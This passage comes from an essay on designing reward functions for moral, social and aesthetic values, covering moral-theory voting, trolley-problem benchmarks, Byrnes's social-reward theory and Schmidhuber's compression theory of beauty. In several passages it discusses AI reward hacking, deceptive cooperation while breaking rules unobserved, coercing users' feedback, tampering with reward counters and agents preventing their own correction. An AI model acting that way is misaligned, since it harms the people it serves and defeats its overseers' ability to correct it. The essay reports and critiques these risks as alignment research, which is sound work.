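Ecoffet and Lehman think a moral theory's influence should depend only on how confident the agent is in it, and they tested two voting schemes based on this idea. In the first, Nash voting, a separate program represents each theory and has a fixed number of votes to cast, which are scaled by the agent's confidence in that theory. When there is only one decision to make, each program casts all its votes for the option its theory ranks highest. The theory the agent has more confidence in therefore wins, regardless of how many lives are at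 stake.

Nash voting also overlooks compromises. In a variant of the trolley problem, the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit a crowd. Nash voting picks either pushing or doing nothing. The other scheme, variance voting, rescales the scores so that each theory's scores vary by the same amount on average across the situations the agent meets. If the agent has equal confidence in both theories and faces only this one decision, with ten people in the crowd, the calculation goes like this:

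| Option | Utilitarian score | Score for harm caused | The two scores rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 and −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Divert towards two | −2 | −1 | 0.58 and 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 and 0.98 | −0.21 |

Diverting the trolley wins, although neither theory ranks it first. But variance voting has its own flaw. An agent that is 80% confident in utilitarianism and has to choose between one death and five diverts the trolley. If it also has the option of pressing a button that causes a catastrophe, which scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the other theory, it does nothing and five people die. Both theories rank the button last and the agent never presses it, but the −300 stretches the utilitarian scale so far that the difference between one death and five almost vanishes. Nash voting doesn't have this problem. The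 economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting scheme can always respect unanimous preferences and also ignore irrelevant options, unless it relies on chance or lets one voter decide everything. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that the best scheme may depend on the theories and the setting.

A designer can also keep the moral reward separate from the task reward and switch between policies trained on each. In 2019, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pac-Man without eating ghosts, although the game awards 200 points for eating a frightened one. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from demonstrations of such play, and the inferred reward for eating ghosts was −0.97. They trained one policy on this reward and another on the game's points. A separate program chose which policy to follow at each moment, and a setting controlled how much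 it favoured each. Depending on the setting, Pac-Man either left the ghosts alone or scored more points.

Knoks and Slavkovik argue that nothing in this design should be called a moral policy. The inferred reward mixes the demonstrators' interest in winning with their restraint towards ghosts, so it represents neither morality nor self-interest. This matters less to a designer who only wants the agent to leave the ghosts alone, which it did, than to someone who wants to know how much a ghost is worth compared with winning, because the demonstrations show only the two motives combined.

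### Reasons of different kinds

Knoks and Slavkovik ask which moral concept the reward in all these designs most resembles. Rewards come in degrees, but an act is either right or wrong, so a reward cannot be a measure of rightness. Rightness fits the best policy better, since an act with a low reward can still be part of that policy. An act can also be good in one respect and bad in another. Going for a run, for example, improves your health but hurts. The reward for a single step most resembles goodness in one such respect. A single moral reward can represent only one respect, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method is an improvement because its separate rewards can represent several.

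Knoks and Slavkovik reject ranking moral requirements in a fixed order. They borrow a case from the philosopher Peter Singer, in which you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and come across a drowning child. The child's life matters more than the promise. But if the child has only grazed a knee and the friend is waiting for insulin, you should keep the promise, whereas an agent that always ranked children's welfare above promises would stay with the child.

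Weights can handle the knee example, because a small harm can score less than a large one. The objection to weights is stronger when the same thing matters more in some situations than in others. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a car for which saving fuel matters less than punctuality when the passenger has an important meeting, and perhaps more on a leisure trip. It proposes specifying which values take priority in each kind of situation, though some orderings, such as safety over comfort, may stay fixed. A reward function can do the same if the state includes the purpose of the trip, but the designer has to foresee that the purpose matters, as with the parent's role in Stout's school example.

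Knoks and Slavkovik also object to treating the agent's task as a moral value. If safety ranks first, achievement second and comfort third, the agent sacrifices comfort to complete its task, and in their view it has learned to behave immorally some of the time. This seems too harsh for a bumpy ride, which most passengers would accept to arrive on time. But the objection is fair for honesty, which the method would also let a designer rank below achievement.

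A moral reason remains even when a weightier one overrides it. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend to save a child still owes the friend an apology, because the promise still counted. An agent that combines its reasons into a single total reward has nothing left to apologise for, and can justify its act only by saying that it had the highest total available.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) gives the agent a separate component for moral reasons. In the paper's example, a robot has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge, where it may knock people into dangerous water, and other people may already have fallen in. The robot keeps a list of rules that connect facts to obligations. If someone is on the bridge, it must not push them off, and if someone is in the water, it must rescue them. When it cannot do both,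 it follows the rule with the higher priority.

The robot learns these rules from a moral judge, such as a group of people with a stake in what it does. Suppose it ignores a drowning person because it has no rule about people in the water. The judge tells it that the person's presence was a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds the rule. It can learn priorities from corrections in the same way. Other parts of the program carry out the obligations. One part can block any move that would push somebody off the bridge, and a separately trained network steers the robot towards people in the water. The robot still learns how to perform a rescue from rewards, but the rules now determine whether it should attempt one.

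This design makes the robot's conduct easier to justify, because the robot can cite the person in the water as its reason. The problem of ranking remains, because a priority between two rules is still a ranking, though a more local one. If rescue takes priority, the robot may push one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning. Dargasz thinks this is arguably sound reasoning, but also discusses the objection that the framework neglects consequences and how likely they are. The design captures generosity no better than Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' definition does, because the rules turn every reason into an obligation. A robot would have no reason to feed hungry people unless it had a rule about them, which would make feeding them a duty.

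### Trolley problems as a benchmark

In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how well current learning methods follow ranked norms. They built 98 trolley problems as small grid worlds, in which an agent tries to reach a goal and can pull levers or push people along the way. It earns 100 task points for arriving, loses one for each step, and loses 100 if it is harmed. A separate score between 0 and 1 measures how well it follows the norms. Higher norms are weighted so heavily that a small improvement on one counts for more than perfect obedience to all the norms below it. With two norms, the weights are typically 200 and 1.

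In one problem, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and one dies if it pushes him onto the track. The score depends almost entirely on which norm comes first:

| Choice | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm comes first | Score if minimising deaths comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the man | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

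In the first ordering, saving two lives by pulling the lever adds only 0.002 to the score, so an agent can score very well without intervening. In one set of problems that also involved self-sacrifice, an agent that chose its moves at random scored 0.955, presumably because it rarely pushed anyone.

Rosen and colleagues compared this random agent with four trained ones. The first learned from task points alone. The second learned from task points minus a weighted moral cost, much as in Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method. The other two used established safe-learning techniques to earn as many task points as possible while keeping the moral cost below a limit.

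Rosen and colleagues conclude that safe-learning methods often fail at such dilemmas. One of the two methods did worse than random moves in most of the published comparisons. The agent with the simple weighted cost had the highest score in all fourteen, ranging from 0.786 to 0.996. So the most direct way of adding morality to a task reward worked best, at least when the designers knew the norms and their order beforehand. But the cost used in training came from the same ranked norms as the final score, so the result doesn't show that the agent would do well by other people's norms.

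One of the benchmark's rankings also makes heroism a requirement. It places the agent's own safety below that of people and animals, so an agent that does not throw itself in front of a trolley to save a dog gets a lower score. The two agents that best protected people and animals under this ranking did so by sacrificing their own safety. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order cannot represent a tragic dilemma between norms of equal force. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had set such dilemmas aside, arguing that if there are good arguments for every option, a machine can do no more harm than a person by choosing any of them.

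## Compassion as a built-in reward in the brain

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks evolution gave the human brain a reward function, part of which makes people care about one another. He thinks understanding that part could help designers write a reward function that makes a machine care too.

### An argument from existence

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) compares the brain to a program that learns board games. The program becomes very good at winning if it gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and very good at losing if a programmer swaps the two numbers. Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the brain's rewards, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good, while much larger regions learn how to act on them. People who learn this way sometimes end up caring about others, so at least one reward function can produce an agent that cares.

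This goes further than the mathematical result that some reward exists for almost any behaviour, because using that result to produce goodness requires a designer who already knows what a saint would do. Evolution had no such designer. Genes contain nothing about forgiving debts or crediting a junior colleague, but some adults do both. If Byrnes is right, a fairly simple reward and a lifetime of learning can be enough to produce such behaviour.

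Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain uses reinforcement learning at all. Byrnes told a reader that much of the dispute is about how broadly to define the term. He also remarked that people learn to drive with very little instruction. Another reader objected that they bring years of experience and drive on roads built for human drivers. Kindness may depend just as heavily on families and schools. If so, copying the brain's reward into a machine would not be enough to make the machine kind.

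Kindness might also need no reward of its own. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy is a side effect of how brains learn. Nobody can try every situation, so the brain predicts how rewarding a new one will be from similar ones. Another person's happiness resembles one's own, so the brain finds it somewhat rewarding too.

Byrnes (2024) replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the brain would soon correct this mistake. Tofu and feta look alike, but someone who loves tofu won't keep loving feta after finding that it tastes bad. Similarly, someone who watches Ahmed eat tofu stays hungry, so their brain can learn not to expect a reward from watching. Suppose a baby expects one point of reward from seeing somebody else get a hug, receives none, and corrects a tenth of the error each time. After twenty hugs, the expectation has fallen to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

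A reader suggested that the feeling might last because a small child benefits when its parents are happy. Byrnes answered that people drop the lessons of childhood once circumstances change. Children learn that driving is forbidden and dangerous, then start driving as soon as they are old enough. By the same logic, adults who no longer need their parents should stop caring whether their parents are happy. This reply works only if the brain keeps correcting its predictions. Byrnes grants that evolution may have produced a mechanism that stops the correction, but that mechanism would then need explaining.

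### Four social rewards

Genes can't directly specify a reward for a friend's happiness, because each brain learns and stores the concept of a friend differently. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes an indirect route that starts with crude detectors in the brainstem, which respond to faces, voices and other signs of a person. When one fires, attention turns to the person and, for a fraction of a second, away from signals from one's own body. During that moment, circuits that have learned to recognise one's own pleasure or distress respond to how the other person seems to feel. The brain also learns which thoughts accompany such moments, so thinking about an absent friend can later have the same effect.

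Two further signals turn this into a reward. One classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, and the other, physical arousal, tracks how important the encounter feels. In simplified form:

social reward = importance × friendship × how the other person seems to feel

Friendship is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and the last term is negative when the person suffers. The effect also depends on what the other person is thinking about. Someone who makes eye contact or says hello is thinking about you at the very moment when your brain responds to their feelings, so you learn to want people to feel good about you. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, gives each of the four combinations a name:

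| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

The evidence for this hypothesis is thin. Byrnes calls his account of particular instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best", and nobody has found the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies. He cites experiments in which rats chose a path through a maze that helped another rat, or freed a trapped rat if they felt friendly towards it. But he points out that a rat might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which would take a much simpler mechanism. He found no evidence either way on whether rats make an effort to spite rats they hate.

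If one circuit produces both compassion and the craving for admiration, the theory also has to explain why some people have much more of one than the other. Byrnes suggests that the balance depends on when the circuit fires. A person who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly notices a voice across the room will learn to seek approval more than to relieve suffering. That is possible, but the theory could then fit almost any mixture of the two. It does yield one prediction, that people who are hard to arouse, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but Byrnes hasn't checked it. Better evidence could come from tracing where the brain's face detectors send their signals, or from a complete wiring map of a mouse brain, which he thinks researchers could produce within years.

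### What sympathy gets wrong

Suppose the agent with ten units of food gets one point for each unit it eats, plus this social reward. The other person's feelings count as −8 if that person gets nothing and 0 if they get four units. Friends and enemies have an importance of 1, and someone the agent considers unimportant has an importance of one quarter.

| The hungry person is | Keep everything and watch | Give four units | Keep everything and look away |
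|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 10 − 8 = 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Unimportant | 10 − 2 = 8 | 6 | 10 |
| An enemy | 10 + 8 = 18 | 6 | 10 |

An agent that has to watch will feed its friend, let a person it doesn't care about go hungry, and enjoy its enemy's hunger. By ordinary moral standards, the second and third responses are wrong, because all three people are equally hungry.

The last column is worse, because looking away scores higher than giving even when the hungry person is a friend. Byrnes recognises this problem and says the real puzzle is why anyone ever gives a suffering friend their attention. Part of his answer is that people like to think of themselves as compassionate, because others would admire that. In this example, approval would have to be worth more than four points for giving to score higher than looking away. He also mentions love, and anxiety that makes a distressing sight hard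 to ignore.

The simplest way to avoid the feeling is to look away, but people can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, is hardly a person, doesn't matter, or is actually doing fine. The reward encourages these mistaken beliefs, which make it fail. Slaveholders, for example, had a motive to hold all of them.

People can also feel sympathy for things that don't need it. A teddy bear has a face, and a child may worry about its feelings. For an adult example, Byrnes cites Blake Lemoine, an engineer who tried to help LaMDA, Google's language model. Byrnes takes no position on whether insects can suffer, and his proposed reward couldn't settle the question, because the reward depends on how much something seems like a person.

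The reward depends on how people seem to feel, so it also favours making them feel better against their wishes. Byrnes's examples include slipping antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks, stopping a struggle that somebody finds meaningful, and performing lobotomies. In the table, an agent that secretly drugged its hungry friend into contentment could keep all ten units and score ten. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval usually outweighs such impulses. But that wish did little to prevent lobotomies when doctors thought well of the procedure, whose inventor shared the 1949 Nobel Prize in medicine.

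Even without drugs, people tend to assume that others like what they like. Stout's neighbour at the school gate may have felt real sympathy and still made this mistake. Sympathy can also lead someone to help one person at another's expense, or to make a person feel better today and worse next year. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate their distress to sympathetic friends.

Approval also brings distortions, because people often blame someone who solves part of a problem more than someone who never came near it. Byrnes traces this to the way people learn whom to trust. When Alice is with Bob while he is suffering, they can see how much she cares about him, but if she is abroad, they learn nothing from her failure to help. So a passer-by who gives the hungry person one unit and walks on may get more blame than one who took another street.

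### How approval carries a culture's norms

People get Approval Reward from doing whatever those around them admire. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes imagines having friends who like baggy jeans. Wearing them gives him a bit of pride, because he pictures his friends' reaction. Imagined approval is less rewarding than a real compliment, but it is always available, and he guesses that some people turn to it 10,000 times a day. He would also enjoy mocking a stranger in skinny jeans, which would help enforce the fashion. The same process could make people enjoy being honest, generous or ruthless, depending on what their friends admire.

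Byrnes observes that people care most about the opinions of those they admire, so 13-year-olds adopt the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds. All humans could therefore share one innate reward and still learn very different values, a possibility that the ultimatum games did not rule out.

This account may also explain the abolitionist whose neighbours all approve of slavery. She may care more about a few friends, or about people she has only read about, than about her neighbours. But nearly any conduct would please some imaginary admirer, so this explanation is weak unless someone can identify the admirer independently of her conduct. It also addresses only her motive, not whether she is right.

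A reader also objected that people may punish rule-breakers to win approval once doing so is customary, but nobody would have admired the first person who tried it. Byrnes answered that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, such as a sister who insists on sushi when they want pizza. Onlookers learn from this that anger shows what someone values, so a person can then get angry at a liar to show that they value honesty.

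For approval to shape character, its effects must also outlast the people who give it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner studied this in *Value Internalization* (2024) with an agent on a five-by-five grid. A simulated caregiver gave the agent 0.4 points whenever it reached a green square, and the agent lost 0.045 points with each step forward. Ignoring discounting, a square five steps away was therefore worth 0.4 − 5 × 0.045 = 0.175 points with the caregiver present and −0.225 without. The caregiver left after 6,000 rounds, and the agent soon stopped going to the square.

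Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then added a network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. When the caregiver left, the agent received the predicted rewards instead, and it still reached the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. After training with the caregiver on grids with one obstacle, it kept learning on grids with five until it did about as well as an agent that still had a caregiver. An agent that stopped learning when the caregiver left did worse.

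In another version, a boulder blocked a second player's path, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when that player reached its goal. After the caregiver left, the agent with the internal reward kept moving boulders out of the way, and the agent without one stopped.

When a short upbringing gave the internal reward only a twelfth of the usual data to learn from, the agent went round in loops that earned a lot of internal reward and reached the green square less often. This is reward hacking, and the agent was hacking its own copy of its caregiver's values. Each doubling of the number of rewards the agent experienced cut the prediction error to about a tenth.

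These experiments show that a learned reward can keep an agent helpful after the praise stops. They can't show that children learn this way, because the researchers programmed the crucial step, in which the predictions take over when the caregiver leaves. A caregiver who rewarded the agent for blocking the other player's path would presumably have taught it to value that too. The timing of praise matters as well. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that if the caregiver had praised the agent for moving the boulder, it would have learned to value moving boulders, much as the program in the cooking game learned to value an onion on the bridge.

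### Lying and getting caught

A caregiver can punish only the lies she discovers. Byrnes therefore argues that "negative reward for lying" and "negative reward for getting caught lying" are the same reward, although only the first sounds like a good idea. Suppose an agent gains two points from each lie but loses ten if the caregiver discovers it, and she discovers one lie in ten. On average the agent gains 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1 point per lie. If the penalty rises to 30, the agent loses one point per lie on average, but an agent that can tell when nobody is checking can still gain two points from each lie it tells then.

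Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. Nearly all the rewards that AI researchers use are of this kind. He thinks such rewards will eventually lead a capable AI to pretend to cooperate while it looks for chances to break the rules unseen.

He contrasts such an AI with himself by imagining an all-powerful being called Omega. On the first day, Omega offers to protect 100,000 people from HIV if Byrnes will let a speck of dust irritate the eye of one distant alien. Nobody will ever know, and he accepts. The offers get worse each day, until Omega asks him to sacrifice a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses. An AI with a behaviorist reward would have learned from each undetected deal that such deals bring reward, whereas Byrnes finds the thought of the aliens' suffering as unpleasant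 as stubbing a toe, even though nobody is watching.

This is why Byrnes thinks the brain's reward depends on a person's thoughts as well as on events. A part of the brain that has learned from visible spiders also produces displeasure at the thought of one nearby, so people can't feel safe just by closing their eyes. For compassion, he suggests that this part learns only when people are physically present, so it never learns that hurting absent people is harmless. The internal reward in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agents similarly learned only from the caregiver's rewards, so her absence couldn't teach it that the green square was worthless.

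Unlike the formula with *w*, a reward of this kind could give different scores to a gift made out of care and one made for reputation, because the givers are thinking about different things.

A reward based on how the agent sees itself would also give it a reason to manage its thoughts. An agent that feels bad when it thinks of itself as lying could avoid the feeling by calling its lies tact instead of stopping. People often do this, and it is the same problem as looking away from a hungry friend. A designer would also have to work out which activity inside a machine amounts to the thought "I am lying". Byrnes thinks the brain does this in a rudimentary way, but he doesn't yet know how to write such a reward for an AI.

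### Rewards that users adjust

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, look for rewards in the agent's surroundings instead. They object to training AI on experts' judgements of its proposals, because the AI can then never discover a good idea that the experts fail to appreciate. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will turn out, but someone who eats the cake can say whether it tasted good.

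Many consequences are easy to measure. For a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps into one reward. For someone learning Spanish, it might use exam results. The agent maximises this reward, and the network adjusts it according to how satisfied the user says they are. If the user complains of exhaustion, for instance, the network could give steps less weight and sleep more. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback can guide a great deal of independent learning this way.

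In the ten-unit scene, such a network could measure how hungry the neighbour is, but whether that measurement counts would depend on the user. If the user owns the food and doesn't care about the neighbour, the network will learn to ignore the neighbour's hunger.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes argues that the proposal would fail even for fitness. An agent could raise the step count by strapping the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Silver said on a podcast that feedback would help, because a system that understood people's distress would change course as soon as it upset them. Byrnes replies that once feedback is part of the reward, the agent can gain by forcing people to give good feedback. He also doubts that the adjustable network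 would help, and calls its whole range of options a "snake pit". Even if it can combine a hundred measurements, choosing among the combinations more cleverly doesn't help if every one is dangerous when a powerful agent maximises it.

Today, developers can usually fix a misbehaving agent by switching it off and changing its reward, and Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while. He worries about agents capable enough to foresee the correction and prevent it. Silver and Sutton offered only a sketch, and Silver has said that enormous amounts of research remain. Byrnes has no working reward function to replace it and believes nobody else has one.

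### Reward as a cause of motives

The paint shaker is a danger only if the agent wants a high step count. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) that an agent trained with a reward will usually want something else. He describes someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person comes to want pizza and company.

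The same could happen to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens whatever the robot was just doing, in this case recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it may not want to press it, because that would teach it to care about buttons and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

People avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason. Byrnes points out that some alcoholics change their own rewards to suit what they value by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. Turner adds that evolution selected people for leaving descendants without making descendants their only goal. But Turner doesn't rule out reward becoming a goal. Most people would probably choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure.

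People disagree about how far the argument extends. Turner later limited it to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly after each reward, without planning ahead using a model of the world. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern takes the opposite view, that a broad range of learning programs pursue reward. A program that explicitly searches for the plan with the most reward certainly does. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned what reward is before this kind of training begins. Researchers have since found that such training can make a model side with its grader.

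Suppose a designer gives an agent one point whenever a hungry person eats food that the agent handed over. The agent might come to want hungry people to eat, to want to hand over food, or to want points, and all three motives earn the same reward during training. They lead to different behavior when the person has already had dinner. An agent that wants people to eat is satisfied, while one that wants to hand over food insists on giving them a second dinner, and one that wants points looks for a way to tamper with the counter. So an agent could fail to become generous under a perfect formula for generosity, or become generous under a crude one.

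Turner advises designers to ask what kind of agent a reward will produce, instead of looking for a reward that is safe to maximise. For generosity, that means choosing the training situations as carefully as the formula, and including some in which the person offered food has already eaten. Turner's advice also weakens Tennant and colleagues' argument that moral rewards should be written down partly because people can read them. People can learn from a written reward how the designer trained the agent, but they would have to study the agent itself to find out what goals it has learned.

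## Beauty as a reward for finding patterns

In 1933, long before anyone trained agents with rewards, the mathematician George David Birkhoff published a formula for beauty. He had become interested in the problem almost thirty years earlier, while listening to music. Birkhoff thought that looking or listening takes effort, and that a feeling of value rewards this effort when the object turns out to be orderly. What he called aesthetic measure therefore rises with an object's order and falls with its complexity:

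M = order / complexity

### Squares and stars

Birkhoff defined order and complexity separately for each kind of object, including vases, melodies and poems. *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure* (Douchová, 2015) explains Birkhoff's rules for polygons. Complexity is the number of straight lines on which the edges lie. Order is a sum of points: one for mirror symmetry about a vertical line, one for balance, up to three for rotational symmetry, and up to two for how well the edges fit a grid. A polygon can also lose up to two points for flaws such as very sharp angles, but the polygons below have none.

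| Polygon | Mirror | Balance | Rotation | Grid | Lines | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Equilateral triangle | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.17 |
| Six-pointed star | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

No polygon scores higher than the upright square. Order can't exceed seven points, so a polygon with five or more lines scores at most 7/5 = 1.4. No triangle scores above 1.17, and the other four-sided shapes earn fewer points for order than the square. Birkhoff called this a "theorem", but warned that such mathematics "becomes a mere game if carried too far".

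The square ranks first because Birkhoff chose to award points for the grid. Without those points, it would score 1 and the triangle would rank first. He left out colour, usefulness and the observer's education, so on his account a square is equally beautiful to everyone.

Psychologists soon asked volunteers which shapes they liked, and usually found that the answers did not match the formula. Harold McWhinnie, who reviewed this research in 1968, pointed out that they had measured preference, whereas Birkhoff wanted to measure a quality of the object. The distinction is fair, since someone can find a vase beautiful and not want it in the house. But if people's reactions don't count, it is hard to say what would show that the formula is wrong.

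Mather, Aleem and colleagues (2023) tested what people dislike as well as what they like in *Social groups and polarization of aesthetic values from symmetry and complexity*. They asked 106 people to rate five sets of 49 generated images, with one image in each set for every combination of seven levels of symmetry and seven of complexity. Most people liked high symmetry best, as Birkhoff would expect. But two thirds of the participants fell into two groups whose dislikes he would not expect. The larger group most disliked simple, asymmetrical images, and the smaller group most disliked complex, symmetrical ones. Birkhoff would expect people to dislike complex, asymmetrical images most. Members mostly stayed in the same group from the first set to the fifth, so the split was probably not just noise.

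If symmetry stands in for order and both scales run from 1 to 7, the images the first group liked least score 1/1 and those the second group liked least score 7/7. The formula gives both a middling value of 1, far above the minimum of 1/7. People with more exposure to art were less likely to belong to either group, which suggests that the observer's experience matters. The evidence on such formulas is unsettled, and the review *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation* describes the whole literature as "rather diffuse and contradictory".

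### Interest as bits saved

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes beauty depend on the observer. He starts from compression, which means describing the same data more briefly. An observer who notices a regularity can store what they have seen in fewer bits, the yes-or-no units in which computers measure information. For example, they can store a thousand letters that run ABABAB and so on as "AB five hundred times".

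According to Schmidhuber, the most beautiful of several comparable things to an observer is the one they can describe most briefly. Someone who has seen many faces has a typical face in mind and needs to store only how a new one differs from it, so a face close to the typical one has a shorter description and seems more beautiful. He thinks this is why many people prefer faces like their own, which they see every day in the mirror.

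Beautiful things can still be boring. Something is interesting only while the observer is learning to describe it more briefly, and the reward is the number of bits this saves:

reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

| What the listener hears | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new song with a pattern to discover | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
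| A tune the listener knows completely | 150 | 150 | 0 |

The familiar tune has the shortest description, but the listener has nothing left to learn from it, and the noise has no pattern to learn. An agent with this reward would look for songs that are strange enough to teach it something but familiar enough to learn quickly. Schmidhuber suggests that people get a similar reward from jokes, scientific discoveries and new skills. When he taught himself to juggle, he noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved, and his daughter later grinned the same way when she first stood up.

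This reward depends on what the agent has already learned as well as on what it hears, so it is a Markov reward only if the state includes the agent's knowledge.

An agent could have maximised Schmidhuber's first version of the reward, from 1990, without learning anything. It rewarded prediction errors, on the assumption that errors lead to learning, so an agent could have watched a screen of random noise, where its predictions would always be wrong. The 1991 version instead rewarded improvement in the agent's predictions, so watching noise no longer brought a reward. The designer also has to subtract points when a description gets longer. Otherwise an agent could learn the song, forget it and learn it again, gaining 100 points each time.

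Even when nobody cheats, the reward fits learning better than it fits beauty. A commuter who works out the timing of a set of traffic lights may save as many bits as a listener who works out the structure of a fugue, but few people would call the traffic lights beautiful. Under Schmidhuber's separate definition of beauty, a blank canvas should be more beautiful than any painting because it takes hardly any bits to describe. He avoids this by comparing only things that the observer considers comparable, but the theory then relies on the observer to decide that a blank canvas and a Vermeer aren't comparable.

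### What the listener already knows

The theory's main advantage over Birkhoff's is that it can explain differences in taste without giving people different reward functions. Schmidhuber's example is Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music, which is less popular than pop music but tends to appeal to people who have studied its rules. If a trained listener needs 600 bits to store such a piece on first hearing it and 450 after a few more, the listener gains 150 points. Someone who has never heard anything like it might go from 1,000 bits to 990 and gain only ten. After twenty years of listening to Schoenberg, the trained listener might gain nothing more from his music and prefer a folk song.

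The same explanation could apply to differences between cultures, since people who grow up with different music learn different patterns. Byrnes's account of approval similarly has one innate reward and many learned values.

But Horgan and Timmons's objection to tying "good" to a community's rewards also applies to this account of beauty. If "this piece is beautiful" means that the speaker can describe it briefly, a trained listener who says so and a newcomer who denies it can both be right. Yet critics who argue about Schoenberg think that one of them is missing something. Schmidhuber could reply that the newcomer is missing a pattern, and sometimes critics do mean that, but this doesn't explain how two experts who know the same patterns can still disagree.

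Researchers can test the role of learning by playing people music in a system that no culture has taught them. *Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward* (Kathios, Sachs and colleagues, 2024) used melodies in the Bohlen-Pierce scale. This scale repeats where the frequency of a note triples, while most musical systems repeat at the octave, where it doubles. Across nine studies, 1,185 participants heard some melodies up to 16 times and then rated them, along with versions whose endings broke the pattern. They tended to prefer melodies they had heard more often and endings they could predict. The results were similar in the United States and China.

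These effects were tiny. In the first four studies, exposure and endings together accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in how much people liked the melodies. The third of listeners who generally got the least pleasure from music became as familiar with the melodies as the others did, but their liking did not keep rising as they heard them more. If saving bits were rewarding in itself, their liking should have kept rising too. The reward may be weaker in some people, but accounting for that would require a personal constant, much like the α and β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

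In other experiments, people preferred a moderate amount of surprise. *The association between liking, learning and creativity in music* reports this for single notes in an artificial scale, and *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences* reports it for whole melodies in two large samples. Schmidhuber's theory predicts this, because very predictable music leaves nothing to learn and very unpredictable music is too hard to learn. But the result also fits the older idea that one mixture of the expected and the unexpected is ideal, which Schmidhuber rejects. He proposed a better test, in which people learn a sequence and report how rewarding it is at each stage. Their pleasure should peak when their predictions are improving fastest and disappear once those predictions are perfect.

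The details of the surprise experiments conflict. In *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences*, listeners preferred small surprises when a melody was generally easy to predict and larger ones when it was hard to predict. *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies* describes an earlier experiment with roughly the opposite result, in which listeners liked surprises when they had been fairly sure what was coming. According to *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal*, Cheung and colleagues found the same result as the earlier experiment with chords from pop songs. Differences in the melodies and methods may explain the conflict. Researchers took both results as support for the idea that people enjoy music because they enjoy predicting and learning. Because this idea fits opposite results, it needs to be stated more precisely before either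 result can be strong evidence for it.

Cross-cultural research gives the theory mixed support. Wang and He (2026), in *Adolescents' cross-cultural aesthetic preferences are shaped by cultural background*, asked 400 Chinese and Western teenagers to rate art from both traditions, and found that the teenagers' culture and the art they had seen influenced what they liked. This fits the idea that taste depends on knowledge, though teenagers may also like what their friends and teachers admire. *Structure of Musical Dislikes* compares the music that people dislike in several countries. Chinese participants described the music they disliked as more complex than other participants did, which the theory could explain, since people with different musical knowledge find different music complex. But a basic displeasure at some music was fairly similar across the countries, so some sounds may be unpleasant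 whatever the listener has learned.

### Why "graceful" has no recipe

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, gives a reason to doubt any formula for beauty. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale pink and slightly curved. Seeing that it is delicate also takes taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things, not a personal liking. He grants that the vase is delicate because of its colours and curves, but argues that no description of such features can guarantee that a thing is delicate, graceful or beautiful.

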